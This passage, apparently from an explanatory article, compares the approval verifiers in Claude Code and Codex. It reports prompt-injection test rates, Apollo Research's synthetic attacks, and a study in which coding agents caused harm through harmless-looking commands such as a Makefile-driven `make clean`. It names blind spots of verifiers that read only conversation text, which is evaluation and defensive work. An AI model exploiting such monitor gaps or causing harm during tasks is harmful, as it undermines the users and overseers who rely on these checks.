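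A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that the approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A verifier trained to imitate them would learn to approve nearly everything.

### Tests by outside researchers

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly, with 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 per cent succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03 per cent with Full Access.

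The comparison shows more about the models than about their verifiers. Only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test used versions from July, before OpenAI updated its reviewer, and excluded the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

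Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also worked with Anthropic to test auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of that test set was new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the attacks Apollo had shared. OpenAI's own testers also misled Auto-review into approving some commands, but the company doesn't say how often.

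Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Singapore Management University report a less favourable result in *Shall We Approve?*. They gave a coding agent 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm. The agent caused harm in 14.8 per cent of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7 per cent without any approval step. On a second set of 102 tasks, in which a harmless-looking command ran a damaging program, the figures were 62.7 and 71.6 per cent. The difference on the second set is small enough to be due to chance.

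Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, and used GLM-5.3-Flash from Z.ai as the agent, so these figures don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. The runs without approval also used a different agent program, which may account for part of the difference.

The second set does show a limit of any verifier that reads only the conversation and the command. Suppose a user asks the agent to clear out old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This could delete temporary files or the source code, depending on the instructions in the project's Makefile, but the verifier gets the same text either way. Claude Code's classifier could read the Makefile among the agent's tool calls if the agent had written it during the session, but not if it already existed. Codex's reviewer is allowed to look at files before deciding, though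 OpenAI says it rarely does.

Wu and colleagues built a verifier, Caper, that runs a command in an isolated copy of the project without network access, records the effects and gives a model a short report of them. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier inside Claude Code, with the same models in both roles, the rate of harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on the first set and from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on the second.

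Caper also blocked fewer safe commands. Each dangerous task in the second set had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. A model that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins without the report of effects and 1.0 per cent with it.

The method suits local commands, whose effects the program can undo. It can't undo a sent email or a payment, and a program might behave differently when it runs again. Wu and colleagues didn't test Codex's reviewer, because in the default sandbox most of the harmful commands would never have reached it.
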